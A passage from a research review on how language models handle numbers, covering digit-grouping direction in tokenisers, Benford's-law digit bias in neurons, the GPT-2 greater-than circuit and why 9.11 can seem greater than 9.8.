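Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so commas probably don't help simply because people often write large numbers with them. Commas might also help by adding tokens, which give the model more passes in which to compute. To check this, Singh and Strouse placed separators after every three digits from the left, and in another test added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change raised accuracy to the level with right-to-left grouping.

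They then gave GPT-3.5 100 problems for each of 13 combinations of operand and answer length. Under left-to-right grouping, it solved about 94% of the problems in which the answer was as long as one of the operands. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In almost all of these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

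Singh and Strouse suspect that the cause is misalignment between the chunks of the operands and those of the answer. The worked example supports this, since the model gets the first token right but gets the fourth digit of 12467 wrong. That digit, the 6, comes from the first chunk of each operand but belongs in the second chunk of the answer.

Misalignment between the two operands seems to cause far fewer errors. In six of the nine combinations where the answer was as long as one of the operands, the operands differed in length, so their chunks did not line up. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors on the 900 problems across all nine combinations, so it must have solved at least 90% of the 600 with misaligned operands. It could apparently realign the operands, but it could not handle answers longer than both.

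Under either grouping, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, and nearly all of those were in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that a carry from the next token changes. Llama 3 had similar trouble with six-digit sums when a carry started inside the following token, as described above. Those sums do not test the direction of grouping, because both groupings split six-digit numbers in the same way.

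GPT-3.5 recovered most of its accuracy when the examples prompted it to repeat the problem with commas before answering. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. Its accuracy therefore depends on how it reads the operands as well as on which tokens it has to write. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model can convert between groupings in text but does not do so within a forward pass. However, its success with operands of different lengths suggests that it does at least part of the conversion internally.

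### Other models and other ways of regrouping

*Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (Buckley, 2024) repeated the comma test on more models, using 300 sums of random numbers between one million and one billion.

| Model | Accuracy without commas | Accuracy with commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

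Without commas, GPT-3.5 scored much lower on Buckley's sums than in the original study, and the choice of numbers probably explains most of the difference. About half of Buckley's sums have an answer longer than both operands, compared with roughly 23% of the original 90 if Singh and Strouse drew the numbers evenly within each length. The size of the effect depends heavily on this share, which makes it hard to compare across studies.

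Buckley also found evidence that Claude 3 grouped digits from the right. When asked to copy 1000 with a tight limit on output tokens, the model wrote only "1". With one more token, it wrote the whole number, which is consistent with splitting 1000 into 1 and 000. The evidence is indirect because Anthropic has not published the tokeniser, and it does not show how later Claude models group digits.

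With open models, researchers can change the tokens directly instead of adding commas. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. Accuracy rose from 36.5% with the usual grouping to 70.2% with right-to-left tokens, although the model had never trained on numbers split that way. This is the clearest evidence that the grouping itself matters, because the text of the problems was identical.

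Hugging Face did the same with Llama 3 8B Instruct, and average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. The benefit depended on the operands' length, in a pattern that repeated every three digits. In sums with a carry into a new leading digit, left-to-right grouping did slightly better when the operands' length was a multiple of three. For these lengths the operands have the same tokens under both groupings, and only left-to-right grouping lets the model answer in the format it learned in training. If only alignment mattered, right-to-left grouping would have done better, since left-to-right grouping splits the answer to 999 + 111 = 1110 into 111 · 0, which doesn't line up with the operands.

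Training a model on right-to-left numbers from the start has produced less striking results. Hugging Face trained models with about 1.45 billion parameters on the same data and compared their arithmetic:

| Digits per number | Left-to-right groups | Right-to-left groups | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The two groupings differ by 0.03 even for one-digit numbers, where direction should hardly matter, so their gap for longer numbers may be partly chance. Single-digit tokenisation, which cannot misalign chunks, did much better on the longer numbers. *Number Cookbook* (2024) also found that single-digit tokenisation worked best in models with 0.9 billion parameters. However, *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026) used distillation to give models controlled digit chunks, and found that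 the trade-off between arithmetic and general language ability was no better than with ordinary byte-pair encoding.

There is little evidence on newer models. Singh and Strouse found a smaller gap in a later version of GPT-4, though it widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, and they suggested that larger models can partly overcome the problem. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 336 problems. Some of these models were at least as accurate with commas as without. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly on formatted numbers. It is the only one of the four that splits numbers into single digits, so commas cannot improve its grouping and only add unfamiliar symbols.

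Reddy and colleagues also found lower accuracy when thin spaces replaced the commas, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still read the same groups of digits. This seems to conflict with Singh and Strouse's finding that the choice of separator hardly matters. But Singh and Strouse gave eight solved examples in each format, and in Reddy and colleagues' study just two examples improved results considerably. The results of a comma test without examples can therefore reflect the unfamiliar format as well as the grouping. There appear to be no published tests of grouping direction on models released in 2026.

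### How a model joins the chunks

In these models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the vector at the token 567 is the same whether the full number is 567, 5678 or 567890. The model can determine the token's place value only at a later position.

Right-to-left grouping reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because 123 can still mean 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the vector at a number's last token also encodes the number's earlier chunks. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news text and trained wave-based probes on Llama 3.2 1B. The probes recovered the chunk just before the last one with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth chunk back. A general-purpose method similar to the logit lens recovered number chunks only about half the time, and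 none more than two steps back. Researchers who relied on such a method could wrongly conclude that the model processes the chunks separately.

For 5678, the vector at the token 8 can therefore contain 567 as well. To add correctly, the model also has to represent that exactly one digit follows the 567. The probes did not test whether it does, and the numbers appeared in ordinary text rather than in sums.

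Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, give some indirect evidence on place value. The calculator module they attached to Llama 3.1 8B had to read the operands' digits from the output of an early layer. Training ran into serious problems when each slot in the module stood for a fixed place value, with the units digit always in the same slot, but it worked when the slots counted from the first digit. Early in the network, a digit's distance from the start of the number therefore seems easier to read than its place value, though later layers may well compute place value.

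### What neurons should do under each grouping

No published study appears to have compared individual neurons under the two groupings. Singh and Strouse noted that earlier work on arithmetic circuits had used only single-token operands, and suggested that researchers studying these circuits investigate the fourth-digit error. The claims about neurons below are predictions based on how the chunks combine.

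Suppose sums below 1,000 have given a neuron the label "operand between 500 and 600". If it responds to the value of the operand, it should be active for 567 and inactive for every longer number, whatever the grouping. If it responds to number tokens from 500 to 599, its behaviour should depend on the grouping:

| Operand | Left-to-right chunks | Token neuron | Right-to-left chunks | Token neuron |
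|---|---|---|---|---|
| 567 | 567 | Active | 567 | Active |
| 5678 | 567 · 8 | Active | 5 · 678 | Inactive |
| 1567 | 156 · 7 | Inactive | 1 · 567 | Active |
| 56789 | 567 · 89 | Active | 56 · 789 | Inactive |
| 567890 | 567 · 890 | Active | 567 · 890 | Active |

On the first chunk of a number grouped left to right, the token neuron in effect detects whether the number starts with 5. On the last chunk of a number grouped right to left, it detects whether the hundreds digit is 5. For numbers from 100 to 999, both descriptions fit the same operands as the original label.

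The label "result ends in 4" also becomes ambiguous. Under left-to-right grouping, the first answer token for 5678 + 6789 is 124, which ends in 4 although the result ends in 7. At "=", a neuron that helps to write tokens ending in 4 should be active, but a neuron that responds when the last digits of the operand chunks add up to a number ending in 4 should not. The first chunks here are 567 and 678, and 7 + 8 gives 15, or 16 with the carry. With right-to-left grouping, the last digits of the operand chunks always give the last digit of the answer chunk, once the model has added any carry. Researchers could therefore use longer answers under left-to-right grouping to distinguish these two kinds of neuron, which are hard to tell apart in sums below 1,000.

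Right-to-left grouping would also let a model reuse the same neurons for every chunk, because the calculation is the same apart from the carry. If it does, neurons found on sums below 1,000 should still affect each chunk of a longer answer. Under left-to-right grouping, those neurons should still help with 1234 + 2345, where the chunks line up, but help less with 5678 + 6789.

Carry neurons should be easier to find with right-to-left grouping, where the carry in the example changes the first answer chunk from 11 to 12. With left-to-right grouping, the first operand chunks add up to 1245 without the carry and 1246 with it, so the first answer token is 124 either way. When the answer is longer than the operands, a carry changes the first token only if the chunk sum ends in 9, which happens in about a tenth of sums. A patching search at "=" could therefore miss carry neurons that the model uses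 for the second answer token.

All these differences would shrink if the model converted each number into a code for its place values before adding, because neurons could then follow the thousands or units digit under either grouping. Base-10 codes for single-token numbers make this plausible. However, GPT-3.5 failed almost completely on longer answers, which suggests that it had no complete code of this kind. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, so stronger models might have one.

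Researchers could test these predictions within one model by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same sum under both groupings, or by using commas as a control. The model should be instruction-tuned, because Zheng and colleagues found that models with only pretraining produced garbled text after unusually split prompts. The Trinity models from Sirovatka and colleagues could serve as a comparison, since they were trained with right-to-left grouping from the start and their weights are public. But they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, so a neuron could be inactive just because the model did not select its expert.

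## Neurons that follow how often digits occur in text

A neuron may favour certain number tokens just because they are common in writing, whatever the sum and however the tokeniser groups the digits. Some digits are much more common than others. In many collections of real numbers, such as populations and scientific measurements, about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. This pattern is Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, who confirmed it on more than 20 data sets in 1938. The probability that a number starts with the digit $d$, from 1 to 9, is

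$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

A quantity that grows at a fixed percentage rate illustrates the pattern. It has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only about 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that start with 1 than on numbers that start with 9. Later digits are much more evenly distributed.

In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) investigated whether language models learn this imbalance and make mistakes because of it. They first found that digit frequencies in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the OLMo models closely follow Benford's law.

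### Too many 1s

A model may write many 1s because the correct answers to its problems contain many 1s. Shao and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. It has seven tasks, including division, linear equations and finding the next term of a sequence, with more than 1,000 problems each.

All six models tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in the answers, while 8 and 9 were each well below the 10% expected if all digits were equally common.

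The imbalance was greater when the researchers looked at the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer. In Mistral, these digits closely followed Benford's law. The researchers ran this analysis only on the four models with single-digit tokens, because in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 one wrong token can change up to three digits at once.

The excess of 1s in models' wrong answers can have a purely arithmetic cause, although it has been taken as a sign that models fall back on common digits when they are unsure. Of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, 22% start with 1 and only 4% start with 9. A model that misread a digit and then multiplied correctly would therefore write 1 more often than 9, even without a learned preference. The benchmark can't control for this because it balances only the digits of the correct answers.

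Some mistakes also depend on the right answer in a way that a preference for common digits can't explain. *Close enough?* (2026) found that when the tens digit of a multiplication answer was wrong, it still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time. The correct digits in these cases were split almost evenly between odd and even, so a fixed preference for certain digits would match their parity only about half the time.

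### From digits to neurons

To find where the preference arises, Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to problems where the model was unsure which digit to write. Large digits gained probability gradually from the middle layers onwards, while 1 gained most of its probability in the last few layers. In these late layers, the digits the model favoured also matched the MLPs' output much more closely than the attention heads' output.

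The researchers then measured which digits each neuron favours. They projected its output direction onto the vocabulary, ranked all the tokens and calculated a digit selectivity score for each digit $i$:

$$\text{DSC}_i = \frac{S}{\text{rank}(i)}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=0}^{9} \text{rank}(j)$$

Suppose a neuron gives the token 1 a rank of 5, the token 9 a rank of 90, and the other eight digits ranks that add up to 305. Then $S$ is 400, the score for 1 is 400 / 5 = 80, and the score for 9 is 400 / 90 ≈ 4.4. If all ten digits had similar ranks, each would score about 10.

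The score also depends on the other digits. If they all fell further down the ranking and $S$ rose to 4,000, the score for 1 would rise to 800, even though the neuron would promote 1 no more strongly than before. The score also uses only the order of the tokens, so a neuron with a tiny effect can score as high as one with a large effect.

When the researchers combined the scores of all neurons for each digit, the totals correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. In Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the 1,000 neurons most selective for 1 had higher scores than the 1,000 most selective for 7.

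The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers at most ten digits. Even a straight line that falls from digit 1 to digit 9 has a correlation of 0.86 with the frequencies in Benford's law. The text also came from OLMo's training data, but the published neuron scores are for other models, whose training text is probably similar.

Part of the correlation may come from the vectors that turn the model's final state into token scores, rather than from the neurons. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that these vectors share a direction that encodes each token's average probability. A neuron that points slightly along this direction raises the scores of all common tokens, so it raises 1 more than 9 even if it isn't specialised for digits. Scoring random directions the same way as the neurons would show how large this effect is, but Shao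 and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Removing the neurons

Shao and colleagues next removed the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1, about 46 neurons in Mistral 7B. They did this only at steps where the model was writing a digit, and then allowed it to output only digits. The table shows the results for two of the four tasks they report. The last column is the share of corrected problems minus the change in accuracy.

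| Model and task | Share of 1s before and after | Problems corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, linear equations | 16.2% → 13.0% | 0.8% | +0.5 | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B, linear equations | 14.5% → 10.9% | 1.9% | +0.2 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, linear equations | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, linear equations | 11.0% → 11.0% | 2.1% | +0.3 | 1.9% |
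| Llama 2 7B, sequences | 11.7% → 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0 | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B, sequences | 11.9% → 10.7% | 0.5% | −1.4 | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sequences | 14.1% → 12.4% | 4.7% | +1.3 | 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sequences | 11.4% → 11.2% | 1.2% | +0.5 | 0.6% |

The share of 1s fell in every model and task, though hardly at all for Gemma on linear equations. The largest drop was in Mistral on a task about roots, from 21.6% to 10.7%. This is good evidence that these neurons, though few, make the model write more 1s.

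The evidence that these neurons cause mistakes is weaker. Shao and colleagues checked the corrected answers by hand and found that most of the original errors involved small digits. In one case, the model had copied 14100 as 14110, and removing the neurons fixed the copy. But in five of the eight cases in the table, removing the neurons broke almost as many answers as it corrected, or more, and in the other three it broke at least a third as many. Any small disturbance to a long worked solution will turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and the researchers do not report what happens when they remove random neurons.

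The number of corrected answers also doesn't follow the drop in 1s. On linear equations, Llama 2 lost more 1s than Qwen2.5, but far fewer of its answers were corrected. On the roots task, removing half as many neurons from Qwen2.5 corrected more answers, 6.9% instead of 5.0%.

The accuracy changes are too small to interpret. For Qwen2.5 on linear equations, the same paper reports a change of +0.7 points in one set of results and −0.4 points in a second set, for the same share of neurons.

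Shao and colleagues' abstract describes the pruning results as causal evidence that digit bias from training can affect behaviour, but they say they do not claim that digit frequencies in training text cause the bias. To test whether those frequencies cause it, researchers would have to train models on text with altered digit frequencies.

### How such a neuron could pass as an arithmetic neuron

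Searches for arithmetic neurons cover the same late layers. They usually measure effects at "=", where a model with single-digit tokens predicts the first digit of the answer, the digit Benford's law describes. A neuron that favours 1 will help with every answer that starts with 1.

It can pass a patching test only if its activation varies between prompts, but the activation could vary with something other than the sum.

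*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that when a model is less certain, its output probabilities tend to be closer to how often each token occurs in text. It also identified "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of a small Pythia model. These neurons move the output probabilities towards or away from those frequencies.

Suppose a neuron of this kind raises the probability of common digits when the model is unsure. A researcher patches it on a hard sum whose answer starts with 1, using its lower activation from an easy sum. The probability of 1 falls, so the neuron gets a high patching score for addition. On hard sums whose answers start with other digits, the same patch would help the model, so the average score depends on which answers the researcher included.

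In addition problems, the digit 1 can also be mistaken for a carry. When two numbers of the same length are added, the answer always starts with 1 if it is longer than they are (47 + 85 = 132) and never does if it is the same length (47 + 32 = 79). On such sums, a neuron that helps to write a leading 1 would therefore look exactly like one that detects a carry out of the leftmost column.

No published study appears to have measured how many neurons the two groups share. The closest comparison is in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), which compared arithmetic in GPT-J with prompts that only require the model to find a number in the text. For example, a prompt might give the numbers of two kinds of object that Paul has and ask about one of them. The study ranked the 4,096 components of one late MLP's output vector, which are not neurons in the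 sense used here, and compared the top 400 for each task:

| Tasks compared | Shared components among the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and finding a number | 22% to 23% |
| Arithmetic and recalling a fact | 9% to 10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

The top components for arithmetic and for finding a number overlap more than twice as much as chance would produce, so some components probably help to write numbers in general. But most of the top components for arithmetic ranked lower for finding a number, even though both tasks used answers from 1 to 20. The late MLPs at the last token also accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs in arithmetic, compared with 8.7% in finding a number. A preference for common number tokens should help with both tasks, so it probably doesn't explain most of what these MLPs do in arithmetic.

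Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, describe a late neuron that strongly affects which number a model writes but appears to play little role in arithmetic. They asked Qwen3-4B to choose a number between 1 and 40. When they set one neuron in layer 29 to zero, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%, but the model still answered their basic arithmetic checks correctly. In a larger set of arithmetic problems, zeroing the neuron changed the model's probabilities little on average, though it changed them more on some problems. Huang and Liu do not establish how the preference for 17 arose in training.

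Comparing arithmetic neurons with random ones does not rule out neurons that follow how often digits occur in text. Naganna and colleagues found that removing random neurons did little damage, but most random neurons probably have little effect on any number token. A stricter control would remove neurons that the patching search did not select but that favour the same number tokens as the arithmetic neurons.

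### When whole numbers are tokens

With multi-digit tokens, the relevant statistic is the frequency of each of the 1,000 number tokens, rather than that of ten digits. Benford's law also applies to the first three digits of a number. If they form the number $n$, from 100 to 999, the probability is

$$P(n) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that 0.43% of numbers start with the digits 100 and 0.043% start with 999. Under left-to-right grouping, the first chunk of a long number should follow this pattern, so tokens for low values should be up to ten times as common as tokens for high ones. Under right-to-left grouping, the last chunk contains later digits, which are much more evenly spread.

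People use some numbers more than others, which adds peaks to this curve. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in training text. The tokeniser determines which tokens these numbers make more common. Llama 3 splits 1984 into 198 and 4, and 2024 into 202 and 4, so the years from 1900 to 2029 all add to the counts of the 13 tokens from 190 to 202. Right-to-left grouping splits 1984 into 1 and 984, and 2024 into 2 and 024, so the same range of years adds to the counts of 900 to 999 and 000 to 029 instead.

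A neuron that follows these frequencies could easily get one of the heuristic labels. One that favoured tokens from years might be labelled "result between 190 and 200" in Llama 3, and one that favoured round numbers might be labelled "0 modulo 5" or "0 modulo 10". Fu and colleagues found the same periods of 5 and 10 in plain counts of number tokens.

It is less clear whether models rely on these frequencies in arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found that the accuracy of early GPT-style models was, in some cases, more than 70 percentage points higher on problems with the most frequent tenth of terms than on those with the least frequent tenth. Frequent numbers are often small or round, which makes problems easier, so part of this gap may not be due to frequency. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that accuracy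 on counting tasks followed a number's frequency more closely than its size.

Later results are more mixed. Singh and Strouse tested whether GPT-3.5's addition errors replace the correct three-digit token with a more frequent one. They estimated frequency from the order in which tokens were created during the tokeniser's training. Under left-to-right grouping, 56% of 425 errors produced a token more frequent than the correct one, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the answer was off by one, the model showed no preference for the more frequent neighbour. They found "mild to no evidence" of frequency effects. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) also found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison.

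Further training can also change which numbers a model prefers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every answer when models choose a random number. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, chose multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would predict, excluding the ends of the range. After instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, the models almost never chose these multiples. If token frequency alone determined these choices, the base models should have favoured round numbers.

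In other contexts, tuned models produce mostly round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that when chat models gave investment advice without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. The numbers a model tends to produce therefore depend on the kind of text it is writing, so how often a number occurs in the whole training text may be a poor guide to what a neuron promotes after "=".

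Direct evidence about neurons is missing for models with multi-digit tokens, because Shao and colleagues scored neurons only in models with single-digit tokens. OLMo 2 would be a good model to test because it has multi-digit tokens, its training text is public, and Baeumel and colleagues have already found digit-position circuits in it. Researchers could count how often each number token occurs in that text, especially after an equals sign, and check whether the neurons in those circuits favour common tokens.

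## Neurons that appear to compare numbers

Comparing two numbers can be easier than adding them, because the model may only have to repeat one of the numbers in the prompt, or continue with any number above a certain value. A neuron that always favours high number tokens could therefore help with many comparisons even if it doesn't compare the two numbers.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied comparison in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model. They used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Their main score is the probability of all valid end years minus the probability of all invalid ones. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $P(y)$ is the probability of the two-digit token $y$, the score is

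$$\sum_{y > s} P(y) - \sum_{y \le s} P(y)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817 on 10,000 prompts. A model that always wrote 99 would score 1, so the researchers also checked whether the probabilities depend on the start year. On average, the year just after the start was 6 percentage points more probable than the year just before it. Probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because few wars or pilgrimages in the training text last longer.

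The task depends on how GPT-2's tokeniser splits years. It splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so a prompt that ends in 17 leaves exactly one two-digit token to predict. But it keeps common years, such as 1700, as single tokens, so it never produces 17 followed by 00 in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded these years, along with the first and last remaining year of each century. The experiment covers only the less common years, 768 of the 900 from 1000 to 1899.

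The same prompt would pose a different problem in other models:

| Tokeniser | 1732 | 1745 | What can follow "17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17 · 32 | 17 · 45 | A two-digit token above 32 |
| Single-digit | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 | 1 · 7 · 4 · 5 | A digit from 3 to 9 |
| Llama 3 | 173 · 2 | 174 · 5 | Nothing that occurs in ordinary four-digit years |

In a model that gives each digit its own token, a search at the end of this prompt would find neurons that help choose the decade. The last digit of the start year would matter only when the model predicts the final digit, and only if it had already chosen the start year's decade. In Llama 3, the prompt would produce a rare sequence of tokens.

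### What the neurons in the circuit do

The researchers used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that replaces activations only along chosen routes through the network. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. If a component normally makes years after 32 more likely, the patch causes it to make years after 01 more likely instead, and the score falls.

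A few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the prompt. According to the logit lens, their output promotes the start year's own token. The last four MLPs (8 to 11) then promote later years. MLPs 9 and 10 promote all the tokens above the start year, MLP 11 mainly promotes the first 50 of them, and MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the other three. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 0.727, about nine tenths of the original. When the two inputs were swapped, the score was −0.366.

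No single neuron does the comparison. In MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched one at a time, and each of the most important ones raised the logits of some end years and lowered those of others. In this task, the start year changes a neuron's activation but not its output direction, so each neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of effects on the end years.

Suppose a neuron raises the scores of tokens above 40 and lowers the rest. This is correct after 1740, but after 1720 it would wrongly lower 21 to 40, and after 1760 it would wrongly raise 41 to 60. So the model has to add up the effects of many neurons with different output patterns, and vary how active each one is. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 were together enough to produce a rough version of greater-than.

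Using 01 as the replacement start year may also have affected which neurons ranked highest. Replacing 1790 with 1701 can make the model wrongly favour 89 end years, from 02 to 90, but replacing 1705 with 1701 can do so for only four. Neurons that matter mainly for early start years could therefore score low.

Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the circuit compares quantities or looks up memorised pairs of tokens. There are only about 100 two-digit tokens, so the MLPs could have memorised which ones are later than which. The vectors that reach the MLPs arrange the start years in order, which is consistent with a real comparison, but removing the dimensions that show this order changed the results little. Removing all the start-year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' output lowered the score only from 0.817 to 0.647. The token's written form also affects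 how GPT-2 represents it, since the embeddings for 02 to 09 form a group apart from the other years.

Results on other prompts suggest that the circuit does something narrower than comparing numbers in general. It also worked for price ranges and, with a few extra components, for rising lists of years, and in both the larger number normally comes second. But it also favoured later years after sentences of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be below 32, and it made the same mistake with years BC. After "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 used other components and predicted 32. The circuit's output seems to depend more on the convention of writing smaller numbers before larger ones than on the meaning of the sentence.

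### Later analyses of the same task

The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the study with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLPs' neurons, but few are active at once. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used about 590,000 features for GPT-2 small. Goodfire selected the features that most affected the answer to one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year to see which end years each feature promotes.

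| Start years for which the feature has an effect | End years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Only 11 | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, including invalid ones |
| Odd years | Even years |
| Some years that end in 1 | Years that end in 2 |

The first feature looks like part of a comparison only because of the prompt. After 1711, 88 of the 100 two-digit endings are valid, so a feature that promotes high numbers will nearly always help. After 1790, it would still promote 62, which is too low. But in ordinary text, this feature is most active just before the later years in a list, including a list in Roman numerals. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch.

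The feature that responds only to 11 resembles one entry in a lookup table. The one that promotes years ending in 2 is also active before a 2 in numbered lists, so it may help the model count from 11 to 12. These are features, not neurons, and choosing them from a single prompt favours ones that are specific to 11. Still, they show that a unit can strongly support a correct comparison by tracking a token's ending or by favouring high numbers.

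In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weights of GPT-2's heads and MLPs into separate directions and found that they could prune about 95% of them on this task. They describe the effect on performance as minimal, but exact match was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on two language tasks. A different end year may still be correct, since dozens may be valid, but the paper gives no accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how much of the comparison the remaining directions preserve.

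Labels for the larger components also need care. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent re-explain six published circuits, including this one, and they warn that an expert's label can be incomplete when a component behaves differently on different inputs. In another circuit, experts had labelled an attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of 150 examples of ordinary text. "Greater-than" is incomplete in the same way, because the GPT-2 circuit is also active when the correct answer is smaller.

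### Why 9.11 can look greater than 9.8

Language models have often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.8. The two tokenisation schemes present these numbers differently:

| Scheme | 9.11 | 9.8 | First tokens that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit | 9 · . · 11 | 9 · . · 8 | 11 and 8 |
| Single-digit | 9 · . · 1 · 1 | 9 · . · 8 | 1 and 8 |

If two decimals have the same whole-number part and end in .11 and .8, the one ending in .8 is larger. With multi-digit tokens, a neuron that correctly compares whole numbers would give the wrong answer, because 11 is greater than 8. The model has to treat 11 as eleven hundredths and 8 as eight tenths. With single-digit tokens, the first difference is between 1 and 8, and comparing those digits gives the right answer.

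A model with single-digit tokens can still compare numbers incorrectly. It might treat 9.11 as greater than 9.8 because 9.11 has one more token, and among whole numbers the longer one is always greater. The model can also put the digits back together. Levy and Geva found that in Mistral 7B, the vector at a number's last digit contains all the digits. A neuron that takes this vector as input could again compare 11 with 8.

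The error may also come from the training text. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. In 2024, the AI research lab Transluce reported that neurons for Bible verses and dates contributed to the error in Llama. Removing the verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on comparisons by 21 percentage points.

The labels come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and released a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, but "Bible verses" may still be too specific. Llama splits 9:11 into 9, a colon and 11, which differs from 9.11 only in the punctuation. A neuron that responds to any two number tokens with a punctuation mark between them would be active on many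 verse references, and also on dates, times and decimals.

The 21-point gain is good evidence that these neurons affect comparisons. A patching search on pairs such as 9.11 and 9.8 would therefore probably rank them highly, even though they make the model worse at comparing numbers. That ranking alone would not justify calling them comparison neurons.

The result also doesn't show how much of the error comes from tokenisation, because verse numbers and multi-digit tokens both make 9.11 seem greater than 9.8. The pair 9.311 and 9.8 could help separate the two causes. Llama reads 311 as one token, so comparing it directly with 8 would still give the wrong answer, but no chapter of the Bible has 311 verses.

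### Neurons that signal which number is greater

In the GPT-2 task, the answer could be any of dozens of tokens, so no neuron could produce the whole pattern alone. If a model only has to choose between two given numbers, one neuron can represent the result by being positive for "second" and negative for "first". *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reported such neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which uses single-digit tokens.

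The prompt gave one solved example and then asked for the greater of two numbers from 10 to 99, as in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model got all 8,010 ordered pairs of different numbers right. According to Hindupur and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. By layer 13, the vector at the first number has a component along one direction that rises with the number's size.
2. At the last digit of the second number, an attention head in layer 14 adds the size of the first number to the vector, along a different direction from the size of the second.
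3. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond to limited areas of this combined space. Some are active when a number lies in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers only within a range.
4. Neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine these signals and indicate almost perfectly which number is greater, over the whole range.

The combined vector in step 2 contains the sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}_1 f_1(y_1) + \mathbf{v}_2 f_2(y_2)$$

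where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are the two directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction.

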